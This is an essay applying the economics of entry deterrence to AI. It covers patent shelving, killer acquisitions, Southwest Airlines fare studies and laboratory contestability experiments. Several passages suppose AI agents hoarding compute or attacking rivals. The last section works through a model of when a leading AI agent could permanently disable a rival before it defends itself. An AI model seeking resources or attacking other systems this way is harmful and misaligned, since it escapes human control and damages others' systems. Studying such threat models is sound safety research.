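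An incumbent may win a patent and then shelve it. Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, cites the Romanoff Caviar Company, which said in 1976 that it had developed a synthetic caviar but would not sell it in the United States unless the Soviet Union introduced one first. He is wary of taking such stories at face value, but his model explains why a firm might do this. Suppose the old technology earns 100, and the new one would earn 110 but cost 30 to put into use. A newcomer that won the patent would use it, earn 80 and leave the incumbent with nothing. If the incumbent won, it would shelve the patent and keep its 100, so it has more to gain from winning and spends more on the research. Rasmusen adds that shelving the patent can be good for society because it saves the cost of adopting the technology.

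In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objects that the argument assumes firms cannot sell patents. If they can, the firm that is better at research wins the race. In the example with profits of 100 and 30, a newcomer that won could sell the patent to the incumbent for any price between 30 and 70, and both would be better off. The monopoly survives, but the incumbent buys out its rival instead of outspending it on research.

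Buying rivals can also attract more of them. An incumbent that can start a damaging price war may find it cheaper to buy a newcomer than to fight it. Rasmusen points out that firms may then enter only because they expect the incumbent to buy them, so a stronger threat of a price war can attract the entrants it was meant to deter.

The closest parallel to a patent for AI systems may be a scarce input such as advanced chips. If the chips go to the highest bidder and a rival cannot compete without them, the leader might buy chips it has no use for, because it is better off leaving them idle than letting the rival have them. This would apply to a company, and also to an AI agent that controlled its own budget and had something to lose from a rival. Buying up chips would stop working once the rival could get enough compute elsewhere or manage with much less.

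### When the newcomer has more to gain

The incumbent's advantage in bidding depends on the old technology still being worth something after the new one arrives. Suppose the old method costs 60 per unit and a new one costs 10, with the same demand as before. A firm with the new method would charge 55, which is less than the old method costs, so nobody could keep selling with the old one. Kenneth Arrow called an innovation like this drastic. The new method would raise the incumbent's profit from 400 to 2,025, a gain of 1,625, while a newcomer would gain the full 2,025.

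In an auction the difference would disappear, because an incumbent that lost would also lose its 400, and both firms would bid up to 2,025. But research is rarely much like an auction. In a reply to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983, Jennifer Reinganum assumed that spending more on research makes an early discovery more likely without guaranteeing it. If a firm's chance of success is *h* per month, the probability that it makes the discovery within *t* months is

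1 − e^(−*ht*).

At a rate of 0.1, for example, the chance of success within ten months is about 63%. The incumbent keeps earning its 400 until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than the newcomer and spends less. In a later version with many challengers and a series of drastic innovations, each new leader again spends less than any of its challengers.

However, Gilbert reports that an incumbent can invest more than twice as much as a newcomer under plausible assumptions, even though discovery is uncertain, if the old technology is still a close substitute for the new one. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) also credits Reinganum with showing that the incentive to preempt is strongest when an innovation is not drastic.

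Reinganum's assumption oddly implies that past research does not help. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. When experience counts and the outcome is certain, the leader can make the others give up, as in Stiglitz's patent race. If luck also matters, followers sometimes overtake the leader. Ulrich Doraszelski found in simulations that followers may even invest more than the leader, because a leader with a large stock of knowledge can rely on it and invest less.

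AI development seems to have features of both kinds of model. Data, tools and trained staff accumulate, which favours the leader. But a new method that makes earlier AI systems obsolete would be close to Arrow's drastic innovation, and the leader's present income would give it less reason to hurry. An AI agent that is comfortable in its position could also have less reason to hurry, unless it would lose more than income by losing that position. An agent that expects a successor to replace it altogether has no old profits to fall back on. Reinganum's incumbent has none either, yet it still spends less than its rival as long as the danger is not too immediate.

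### Contracts that keep rivals out

Long contracts can help a newcomer, as Stefanadis argued, but an incumbent can use them first. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give a simple version of a 1987 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, with numbers that are multiplied by 100 here. A buyer values a product at 100, the incumbent's cost is 50, and a newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, the newcomer enters whenever its cost is below 50, which happens half the time. The buyer pays 50 if the newcomer enters and 100 if it doesn't, so it gains 25 on average.

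Now the incumbent offers a contract with a price of 75 and a penalty of 50 for leaving. The buyer is no worse off, because it gains 25 for certain. But a newcomer has to charge 25 or less to make up for the penalty, so the chance of entry falls from a half to a quarter. The incumbent's average profit rises from 25 to about 31. Only the newcomer, which is not a party to the contract, loses. For example, a newcomer with a cost of 40 stays out even though it could supply the buyer more cheaply than the incumbent.

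The penalty may not keep out a newcomer with a cost of 40, because the buyer and the incumbent could agree to reduce it and share the savings. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone undoes the exclusion, but that the exclusion returns if the model also allows for investment. An AI company could use similar contracts with its customers or chip suppliers. An agent could do so only if others had a way to hold it and its partners to the terms.

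### Which response pays

What the incumbent does depends largely on the cost of entry. The table uses the earlier market with a unit cost of 20 and assumes that the incumbent can commit to an output.

| Cost of entry | Incumbent's best response | Its output | Price | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 or more | Ignore the threat | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 225 | Build up | 50 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 100 | Build up further | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
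| Below about 34 | Let the rival in | 40 | 40 | 800 |

As entry gets cheaper, the incumbent at first builds more, because it takes more output to make entry unprofitable. Once entry is cheap enough, keeping the newcomer out costs too much and the incumbent lets it in. A moderately stronger challenger could therefore make a leader accumulate more, while a much stronger one could make it accept competition. If the incumbent cannot commit to its output, as in Dixit's version of this market, it also has to let the newcomer in when entry costs 225.

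A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes investments that would make an incumbent compete harder after entry from those that would make it compete less hard. To deter entry, an incumbent overinvests in the first kind, such as cost cutting, and underinvests in the second. It may also limit advertising that enlarges the whole market, since newcomers would benefit from the extra demand. For the same reason, a leading AI company might avoid drawing attention to a profitable new use for its models, though this is not the kind of holding back that people who hope for restraint have in mind.

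An incumbent seems to hold back only if it cannot respond quickly to entry, as in the contestable market, or if holding back is evidence of an efficiency that rivals cannot see directly. Buying out rivals makes most sense when there are few ways into the market, competition would destroy much of the profit, and the law allows it. In the United States, regulators cited harm to innovation in 41 of the 109 mergers they challenged between 2000 and 2003, according to Gilbert. If the next technology is uncertain and likely to make the present one obsolete, the incumbent may do less to develop it than its challengers and lose its lead.

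Building up looks more attractive for AI agents than for ordinary firms. An incumbent firm that adds capacity only to deter a newcomer gives up some profit, whereas compute and money help an agent with almost any goal, even if no challenger appears. An agent that no court could punish might also find it easier to disable a rival than to outbid it.

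## What have threatened incumbents done in real markets and laboratories?

The threat of entry is hard to study because when a monopolist charges low prices, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it fears a newcomer or has low costs. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, worked around this problem by following the growth of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, between 1993 and 2004.

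### Southwest at both ends of a route

When Southwest starts flying from an airport, it does not immediately fly from there to every other airport it serves. In October 2006, for example, it began nonstop flights from Washington Dulles to Chicago and three other cities. It already served Cleveland, but did not yet fly between Cleveland and Dulles. United and Continental flew that route, and could now expect Southwest to join them before long.

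Goolsbee and Syverson's data end before the Dulles case, but they include 704 routes where Southwest served both airports before it flew between them. Once Southwest served both airports, it had an 18.5% chance of starting flights on the route in the next quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore treated the moment Southwest began serving both airports as the start of the threat. They compared the major airlines' fares on each route with the same airlines' fares there two to three years before the threat began.

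| Stage | Incumbents' average fares |
|---|---|
| Southwest first serves both ends | 17% lower |
| At least three quarters later, still not flying the route | 24% lower |
| Southwest starts flying the route | 21% lower |
| Up to three years after the threat began, with Southwest flying the route | 29% lower |

More than half of Southwest's total effect on fares therefore came before it began flying the route. On a $400 ticket, the threat lowered the fare by about $68, and the threat and entry together lowered it by about $116. The 24% figure is harder to interpret because it covers only the routes that Southwest stayed out of for longest, and Southwest may have stayed out because the incumbents had cut their fares so much.

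Incumbents' fares began to fall about nine months before Southwest served both ends of a route. This timing is plausible because Southwest usually announced its arrival at an airport about six months ahead, and people in the industry probably heard earlier.

Another possible explanation is that Southwest chose airports where costs were falling, which would have lowered fares anyway. Goolsbee and Syverson checked this against the same airlines' fares from the same airports to places Southwest did not serve. Allowing for those fares lowered their estimate of the early cut only from 17% to 15%. The cuts were also very local. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, fares on the equivalent route from O'Hare, across the city, did not fall. If a leading AI company behaved the same way, a challenger in legal software might lead it to cut prices for law firms but not for its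 other customers.

### Were the airlines trying to keep Southwest out?

An incumbent airline that cuts fares before a rival arrives may be trying to deter it, or may have accepted that the rival is coming and want to win customers' loyalty first, which economists call accommodation. Goolsbee and Syverson tried to separate these motives by studying 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it started serving the second of the route's two airports. Southwest had announced these flights in advance, so incumbents had little hope of deterring it. They made no significant cuts on these routes before it arrived, which suggests that the cuts elsewhere were meant as a deterrent. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal cuts on both kinds of route.

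They also found some evidence for the loyalty explanation. In an earlier draft, they reported smaller cuts on holiday routes than on routes with many business travellers, who use frequent-flyer programmes the most.

Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison proposed a better test in 2011 of whether an incumbent is trying to deter entry or only preparing for it. An incumbent has no need to deter entry into a market that nobody would want to enter, and no chance of deterring entry into a very attractive one. If it is trying to deter entry, its efforts should therefore be greatest in moderately attractive markets. If it is only preparing for a competitor, its efforts should keep growing as entry becomes more likely.

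One study examined drug companies whose patents were about to expire, using market size to measure how attractive each market was to generic makers. Companies in medium-sized markets advertised less than those in small or large ones and were more likely to cut their advertising just before the patent expired. This fits the theory that threatened incumbents spend less on advertising that would also create demand for newcomers' products.

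Gedge and colleagues, whose model has an incumbent repeatedly using low prices to show that its costs are low, applied the same test to 65 routes on which one airline carried most of the passengers. They first estimated the chance *ρ* that Southwest would enter each route within a year, from the size of the cities, the distance and similar facts. They then estimated how the incumbent's fare per mile, in dollars, changed when the threat began:

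change = 0.014 − 0.721*ρ* + 0.921*ρ*².

The change in fares is close to zero when the chance of entry is 2%. The biggest cut, about 13 cents a mile, comes at a chance of 39%, and the change returns to zero by 76%. Fares had averaged about 54 cents a mile before the threat, so the biggest cut was almost a quarter of the average fare. Above 76% the formula implies that the threat raised fares, but this is probably an artefact of fitting a simple curve to few routes, as only about a fifth of all the routes had a chance of entry above 51%. Still, it is hard to see why an airline that cut fares only to build customer loyalty would cut them most where entry was uncertain.

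Passengers could sometimes already fly Southwest on these routes by changing planes. If this had caused the cuts, they should have been largest where Southwest's connections were most convenient, but Gedge and colleagues found the opposite. Southwest also carried less than 1.5% of passengers on these routes before it entered, while the incumbent carried more than 80%.

The incumbents kept their fares low for as long as the threat lasted. Fares were about 10% lower in the first quarter of the threat, 13% lower after five quarters and 27% lower after more than three years, although the last figure again comes from routes that Southwest had not entered. In the version published in 2020, Gedge and colleagues report that their model, with realistic values for costs and demand, predicts a similar pattern of cuts across routes. This shows that signalling could explain the cuts, but not that airline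 managers intended to signal.

Some incumbents also signed code-sharing agreements, which let one airline sell seats on another's flights. Goetz and Shapiro (2012) found that incumbents signed more of these agreements when Southwest threatened a route. According to Gedge and colleagues, code-sharing increased most where Southwest was most likely to enter, so it looks more like preparation for a competitor than an attempt to keep one out.

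### Extra seats

Goolsbee and Syverson found no significant increase in the number of seats or flights on threatened routes. The planes were fuller, as one would expect if incumbents cut fares without adding capacity. Lawford (2025) repeated the study in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* with data for 1999 to 2022 and found a different response.

Fares fell by 6% to 8% in the two quarters after Southwest first served both ends of a route, though the size of the cut was statistically uncertain. After Southwest entered the route, fares were 16% to 18% below their original level. Incumbents began adding seats six quarters before Southwest served both ends. The increase ranged from about 10% to 40% before entry, and seats were 43% above the comparison period when Southwest entered. Passenger numbers rose about as much, so the planes were no fuller than before.

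Lawford concludes that airlines now respond to the threat mainly with capacity instead of price. There are a few reasons to be cautious about this:

- The extra seats began to appear a year and a half before Southwest served both ends, much earlier than it usually announced its plans. Growing demand may have attracted both Southwest and the additional flights.
- The sample has only 78 routes, and nearly 60% of them became threatened when Southwest arrived at just two airports, Denver in 2006 and Atlanta in 2012.
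- The method allows for changes in the whole industry from one quarter to the next, but not, as Goolsbee and Syverson's did, for the expansion of a particular airline.
- Southwest eventually entered all 78 routes. If extra seats ever kept it out for good, the route would not be in the sample.

A 2019 study by Ethiraj and Zhou, which Lawford summarises, addresses some of these doubts. It covers 2003 to 2012 and allows for growth at the airport where a route begins. It also found that traditional airlines had about 30% more seats when Southwest first served both ends of a route, and 42% more when it entered the route. They did not cut their fares before entry. Low-cost incumbents added no seats. Gedge and colleagues found that capacity on the routes with one dominant airline did not change significantly at any level of threat. Large airlines therefore seem to have expanded on many threatened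 routes, but it is unclear how much of the expansion was a response to Southwest.

An airline that cuts its fares gives up money to its passengers, while one that adds seats commits more aircraft and crew to the route and may make it harder for rivals to establish themselves there. If AI companies also respond to threats by adding capacity, a credible newcomer would lead the incumbent to acquire more computing power even as its prices fell.

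However, an airline can add seats to one route by taking aircraft from another. These studies count seats on particular routes, so they do not show whether the threatened airlines ended up with larger fleets. Similarly, an AI company could move servers from one product to another without increasing its total resources, which is the quantity that matters for resource seeking.

Lawford suggests that extra seats deter entry better than low fares because they are harder to reverse. That may be true, but an airline can move its aircraft to other routes fairly easily.

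After Southwest entered, incumbents added the most seats on the routes that mattered most to their networks. Lawford measures a route's importance by the share of shortest journeys between the airline's airports that use it. At the time of entry, seat numbers were 38% higher on a route with a share of 2% and 53% higher on a route with a share of 4%. Airlines also seem to have prepared their finances. A 2018 study by Parise found that airlines more exposed to Southwest had more of their debt in loans with more than three years left. Such loans would spare an airline from having to borrow again during a fare war.

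### Is a threat as good as a competitor?

The United States stopped regulating airline fares and routes after 1978, and supporters of contestability theory expected potential entrants to do much to keep fares down. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tested this in 1987. They rejected the idea that airline markets were perfectly contestable but found that potential entrants had some influence.

Later work supports them. In 2007, Gayle and Wu studied airlines in general, counting a carrier as a potential entrant if it served both ends of a route but didn't fly between them. Each additional competitor on a route lowered the typical fare by about 4.5%, and each additional potential entrant lowered it by about 1%. Southwest had a much larger effect. Morrison estimated in 2001 that the possibility of competition from Southwest had saved passengers $3.3 billion in 1998. The identity of the potential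 entrant matters, so the number of firms that could enter a market may be a poor measure of how threatened the incumbent feels.

*Incumbent responses to low-cost airline entry and exit* (Daraban and Fournier, 2009) studied 2,000 busy routes and also found that most of the fall in fares came after entry. The table compares the studies of Southwest, with changes measured from a period before the threat or entry.

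| Study | Years | Fares before entry | Fares after entry | Seats before entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | 1993–2004 | 17–24% lower | 21–29% lower | No significant change |
| Daraban and Fournier | 1993–2006 | 4–6% lower | 15–20% lower | Not studied |
| Gedge and colleagues | 1993–2010 | 10–27% lower | 34–46% lower | No significant change |
| Ethiraj and Zhou | 2003–2012 | No change | 11–18% lower | About 30% higher |
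| Lawford | 1999–2022 | 6–8% lower, uncertain | 16–18% lower | 10–40% higher |

Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that the threat of entry accounted for more than half of the eventual fare reduction is at the high end. On routes with one dominant airline, where contestability theory ought to matter most, incumbents had been charging high fares. They cut those fares by 10% to 13% before Southwest entered, which was less than a third of the eventual reduction.

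Daraban and Fournier also found that after Southwest left a route, fares stayed lower than they had been before it arrived. The incumbents may have feared that it would return, but the evidence for this is thin. Southwest left only 30 of the routes, 22 of them in 2001, when it stopped flying from San Francisco's main airport. It still flew from nearby Oakland and San Jose, so some passengers on the abandoned routes may still have been able to fly with Southwest.

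### Buying a rival's project to end it

An incumbent may also buy the newcomer before it has anything to sell. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this among drug companies in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). Many small firms develop a drug for a few years and then sell themselves to a larger company. Only some of these buyers already have a drug that the new one would compete with. If only the science mattered, buyers with and without a competing drug should continue the projects about equally often.

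Buyers with a similar drug were less likely to continue developing the drug they bought. The difference was greatest when the buyer had the most to lose, because it had few other competitors or its own patent still had a long time to run. From this difference, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to end the project. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies have to notify the competition authorities.

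The estimate depends on the two groups of projects being otherwise alike, since nobody can observe why a particular drug was dropped. It is a share of acquisitions, so it does not measure how often a threatened company buys its rival. It also leaves out cases in which the buyer continues the project, which are better for patients but still remove an independent competitor.

The results fit the theory that an incumbent will pay more to keep its monopoly than a newcomer will pay to enter the market, though here the incumbent buys the newcomer's project instead of doing more research itself. A large AI company could likewise buy a small developer whose model threatened its main product. The threat of entry would then make the large company bigger, and the developer's owners would have little reason to object because they had been paid. An AI agent could do this only if it could own or control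 what it bought.

### Markets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, economists set the costs and demand, so they know which price would maximize a monopolist's profit and which would just cover its costs. Wellford (1993), in *Antitrust*, describes the usual procedure. Each seller sets a price and a maximum quantity without seeing the others' choices. Buyers then shop in turn, and sellers pay production costs only for the units they sell. The participants are mostly students, who keep their profits in cash. Wellford reports that executives and professional traders have generally behaved much like students.

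*Natural Monopoly and the Contestable Markets Hypothesis* (Coursey, Isaac and Smith, 1984) tested contestability in a market of this kind. Unit costs fell as output rose, so one seller could supply everyone more cheaply than two, but two sellers competed for the customers. According to EconPort's *Experiments on Potential Competition Regulating Monopoly Behavior*, prices reached the competitive level in four of the six markets and were falling towards it in the other two.

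Human buyers may account for some of this seemingly strong support for the theory, since people sometimes refuse to pay a high price in the hope of getting a lower one next time. Wellford reports an experiment in which sellers with no competitors made only 35% of the possible monopoly profit on average when they faced human buyers. Later contestability experiments used computers that bought whenever the price was low enough, and prices were still low, so human buyers cannot be the whole explanation.

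A second study, *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs* (Coursey, Isaac and colleagues 1984), made sellers pay a small entry cost that they could not recover. It ran twelve sessions, half with human buyers and half with simulated ones. Prices now followed many different paths and did not reliably settle at the competitive level. Even so, they were generally closer to that level than to the monopoly price, and no seller was able to keep charging the monopoly price. Sellers had to post their prices for a whole round, so the experiment did not test Stiglitz's argument about an incumbent that responds immediately.

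In both studies the sellers chose their prices simultaneously, so the second seller was more like an ordinary competitor than a potential entrant who can see the incumbent's price. Glenn Harrison instead had the incumbent post its price first, which Dasgupta (2004), in *Minding Your Own Business*, says produced stronger evidence for the theory. Brown-Kruse, in *Contestability in the Presence of an Alternate Market*, gave sellers another market where they could earn a small, certain profit. The sellers still made hit-and-run entries into the contested market, and average prices were about the same as when they had no alternative.

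However, Harrison and McKee (1985) found in *Monopoly Behavior, Decentralized Regulation, and Contestable Markets* that regulation designed to give the monopolist an incentive to lower prices was a significantly more effective restraint than competition from a potential entrant. The regulator had to know how much customers would buy at each price, which is hard to know outside a laboratory.

Results also changed when sellers could respond at any moment. In a 1990 experiment by Millner, Pratt and Reilly, whichever seller had the lowest price at a given instant made the sale, and prices never settled. According to EconPort, sellers undercut each other until one gave up and left, and the other then raised its price sharply. Pricing software can always respond this quickly, so this experiment may be a better guide to competition between AI services than the experiments with fixed rounds.

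Dasgupta considers what potential entrants stand to lose. In earlier experiments they had no other important business, but in practice a likely entrant is a firm that already sells something similar elsewhere. In Dasgupta's experiment, each of two sellers had a home market and could enter the other's after seeing the price there. In a monopoly market, customers bought 20 − *p* units at price *p*, and supplying *q* units cost 32 + 2*q*. The monopoly price was therefore 11, which gave a profit of 49 a round, and a price of 4 just covered costs.

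Suppose both sellers have a monopoly at home. One of them can raid the other's market by charging slightly less than 11 and make almost 98 in that round, counting its profit at home. But if the other seller retaliates from then on, neither will make anything again. Let *δ* be the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. Leaving the other seller alone is at least as good as a raid if

49 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 98,

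which is true whenever *δ* is at least one half. A seller whose home market is already competitive has almost nothing to lose, so it should raid whenever there is a profit to make.

The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When both had a monopoly at home, they mostly left each other alone and made close to the monopoly profit. When the potential entrant came from a competitive market, or from one it shared with another seller, prices in the monopoly market were much closer to 4. The experiment was small, with five to seven pairs of markets for each version.

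If AI companies behave like this, two companies that each dominate one business may do little to restrain each other, even though both have the money and technology to enter each other's markets. A start-up with no profits to protect could be a more serious threat. Similarly, an AI agent that already controls a lot of compute might leave the leader alone because the leader could attack that compute in return.

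## When would a leading AI system attack before rivals can defend themselves?

An airline that fears a newcomer can cut its fares, add seats or buy the newcomer out, but it cannot wreck the newcomer's aircraft. A leading AI agent might be able to destroy a rival, for example by breaking into the computers that run it and deleting every copy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when the leader would have enough time to do this.

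Their model concerns AI agents that act on their own, so it does not directly describe the companies that build them. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers another agent that has no defence ready. The outcome depends on how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and the lag, which is the time by which the rival trails the leader. The leader can disable the rival if

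attack time < lag + defence time.

### A race measured in days

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. A rival that trails by 15 days has its defence ready on day 25, counting from when the leader starts work on its attack, so the attack on day 30 fails. If the rival trails by 25 days, its defence is ready on day 35, which is too late. The leader can attack before the rival can defend itself only if the rival trails by more than 20 days.

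The rule favours the leader because the rival starts later. A rival that can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses, and if its lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence would come too late.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In one of their examples, the lag is probably a matter of months, while attack and defence take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. The leader then has at least a 92% chance of being able to win. This figure is based on guesses about the three times, so it illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

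For the 30-day attack, the same method gives the leader about a 13% chance of winning if the expected lag is 15 days and about an 87% chance if it is 25 days. This assumes a standard deviation of three days each for the lag and the attack time, and one day for the defence time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that a shortage of computing power helps the rival, because it slows both attack and defence without changing the lag. Faster AI systems favour the leader unless the lag shrinks too. If both agents worked twice as fast, the attack would take 15 days and the defence five. A rival 15 days behind, which would have survived at the original speed, would not have its defence ready until day 20 and would lose.

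### Is attack quicker than defence?

Security researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the usual reason for thinking that attackers have the advantage in computer security, which is that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to find and fix them all.

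Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more. Suppose a piece of software has ten flaws, and each side has the same independent chance of finding each one. The attacker gets in if it finds a flaw that the defender missed. If the chance of finding each flaw is 10%, the attacker gets in 61% of the time. At 50% it gets in 94% of the time, but at 99% it gets in less than 10% of the time. Better AI could therefore make attacks easier for some years and then much harder.

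*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that equal gains in AI capability speed up attackers more than defenders, because a defender who finds a flaw still has to build and test a patch. In the example with a 30-day attack, suppose AI makes everything ten times faster except for four days of testing. The attack then takes three days and the defence 4.6, so the leader can win even if the rival has no lag. The paper proposes that developers give defenders a new model before anyone else. This would help an AI agent's potential victims only if the agent were not already using the model.

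There is little experimental evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in live contests that rewarded them for keeping their services running. Under strict definitions of a successful defence, attackers had no statistically significant advantage. That does not show the two sides were equal, and neither had the head start that a leader would have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways, partly because both sides can use tools that find flaws. It seems unwise to assume that a rival could defend itself faster than a leader could attack.

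### When is an attack worth the risk?

An agent that could probably win might still prefer to leave its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 0. Attacking is better than peace if the chance of success is more than 60%. In general, the chance has to be greater than

(peace − failure) / (victory − failure).

| Situation | Victory | Peace | Failure | Chance of success needed |
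|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Others retaliate severely after a failed attack | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |
| A failed attack has mild consequences | 100 | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| A failed attack costs nothing | 100 | 60 | 60 | Any chance |
| The rival may later overtake the leader | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Peace gives the leader nearly all it wants | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |

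In the example with uncertain times, the leader's chance of success reaches 60% at an expected lag of about 21 days and 80% at about 24. Severe retaliation would therefore change the leader's decision only if the expected lag were between those figures. Deterrence matters more when the leader is less sure how long everything will take.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a failed attack to be worse than peace, because the leader would have wasted resources and might lose a trading partner or face retaliation. But when they let either agent attack or defend, they treat failure as only slightly worse than peace. If failure is worth 55 instead of 0, the leader needs only an 11% chance of success to prefer attacking. This assumption explains why they conclude that a leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

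They suggest two ways to make an attack less attractive. Developers could give agents goals that discount the distant future or that limited success would satisfy, so that winning would gain an agent little more than peace would. Agents with different strengths could also gain so much from trading with each other that a failed attack would lose them a great deal. A developer would have to arrange either of these before the agents were able to fight.

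The rival should prepare a defence even if the defence has only a small chance of being ready in time, because an attack would permanently disable an undefended rival. It has little to gain from attacking first. If it lags the leader by 15 days, its attack would come on day 45, and the leader needs only ten days to defend itself. The rival's attack would work only if the leader neither attacked nor prepared a defence.

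### Several rivals

If the leader has to disable every rival to be safe, extra rivals quickly lower its chances. With a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and independent outcomes, the chance of beating them all is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

This is just below the 60% threshold, so five such rivals would deter the leader and four would not. It would take ten rivals to deter a leader with a 95% chance against each, and 51 to deter one with a 99% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a leader attacking several targets has to divide its resources among them, which slows each attack.

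The calculation depends heavily on the rivals being independent. If all five run the same software or derive from the same model, one flaw may expose them all, and the chance of beating all five stays close to 90%. If three share one set of weaknesses and two share another, the chance is about 81%. Five companies that adapted the same open-weight model might therefore compete for customers while remaining vulnerable to the same attack.

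The leader may also accept a partial victory. In the independent case, it can expect to disable four or five of its five rivals, and it may tolerate one survivor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave partial victories for later work, but accepting them would make a large number of rivals a weaker deterrent.

More AI projects probably mean shorter lags, because newcomers fill the gaps between existing systems. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that more projects also make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous agents, or to catch such agents early, and that a varied population of AI systems is harder to align by any one method. They are therefore not sure that adding projects would make people safer overall.

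### Not knowing who leads

Each agent may be unsure whether it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty makes both agents more inclined to defend, because an agent that may be trailing is less likely to win if it attacks and more likely to suffer an attack it has not prepared for.

The argument holds for close races but weakens as the gap grows. Suppose, with the 30-day attack and the 10-day defence, that both agents know the size of the gap but each thinks it has only an even chance of leading. Victory is again worth 100, peace 60, and failing or being disabled 0. Preparing a defence doesn't reduce these payoffs.

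| What the agent does | What the other does | Average result, 15-day gap | Average result, 25-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks | Defends | 0 | 50 |
| Defends | Attacks | 60 | 30 |
| Defends | Defends | 60 | 60 |

With a gap of 15 days, defending is better whatever the other agent does. With a gap of 25 days, a trailing agent cannot finish its defence in time, so each agent should defend only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will do the same. An agent that knew it was 25 days ahead would attack and win. Uncertainty therefore still helps prevent an attack, but only if each agent is confident enough that the other will defend.

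Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping agents from learning each other's capabilities. This conflicts with the common view among political scientists that good information prevents wars by helping the two sides find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The recommendation makes sense only if no such deal is available, which is one of the model's assumptions.

### How much depends on the assumptions

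The model rules out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that agents could misrepresent their strength, and that a leader could accept concessions and still attack later. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks similar problems are especially likely between AI systems and humans. If agents could make binding agreements, peace would be more likely.

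The model covers only one encounter, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider reasonable if the first encounter is likely to be decisive. If it isn't, the leader can try again, and five independent attempts with a 20% chance of success each would give it a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. But a rival that survives the first attempt can retaliate, which makes failure worse for the leader. A leader can wait if its advantage is growing, but has to attack now or give up the idea if its advantage is shrinking.

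*Certain outcomes.* In the simple model, anyone who knew the three times would know who wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest a more realistic alternative from the economics of conflict, in which the leader's chance of winning is

*L*^*m* / (*L*^*m* + *R*^*m*),

where *L* and *R* are the amounts of compute that the leader and the rival spend on the conflict, and *m* measures how much an advantage in compute counts. If *m* is 1, a leader with one and a half times the rival's compute has exactly a 60% chance, and it would need nine times as much to reach 90%. If *m* is 3, one and a half times as much already gives it a 77% chance. Nobody knows what *m* would be for AI agents, so a lead in compute by itself says little about whether an attack would be tempting.

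*Complete protection.* The assumption that a rival is safe from every later attack once it finishes its defence is probably the most doubtful of these. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats attack and defence in finance as a continuing race in which both sides grow more capable as they invest and as AI improves. In such a race, the rival that was ready on day 25 is safe only from the attack due on day 30. The leader can start work on a better attack, and the rival has to keep spending to stay safe.

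### How fast would the leader have to improve?

A lead of three months would mean little if AI systems hardly changed in that time. If capability doubles at a steady rate for everyone, the leader's advantage over its rival is

2^(lag / doubling time).

If the leader is three months ahead of its rivals and capability doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable as they are. To be a thousand times as capable with the same lead, it would have to double its capability about every nine days. So the winner of a close race can pull far enough ahead to dominate only if its capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead, and if it turns that capability into an attack before its rivals go through the same growth. If each new model takes three months to train, a three-month lead puts the leader only one generation ahead.

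Uneven growth can make a modest lead more valuable. In an example from Bostrom, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a system takes nine months to reach the point where its growth speeds up, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival's growth speeds up.

Recent measurements are still far from a doubling every nine days. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks that recent AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, have doubled in length about every three and a half months, instead of every seven. On that trend, a system three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it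 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without any AI system doing the research.

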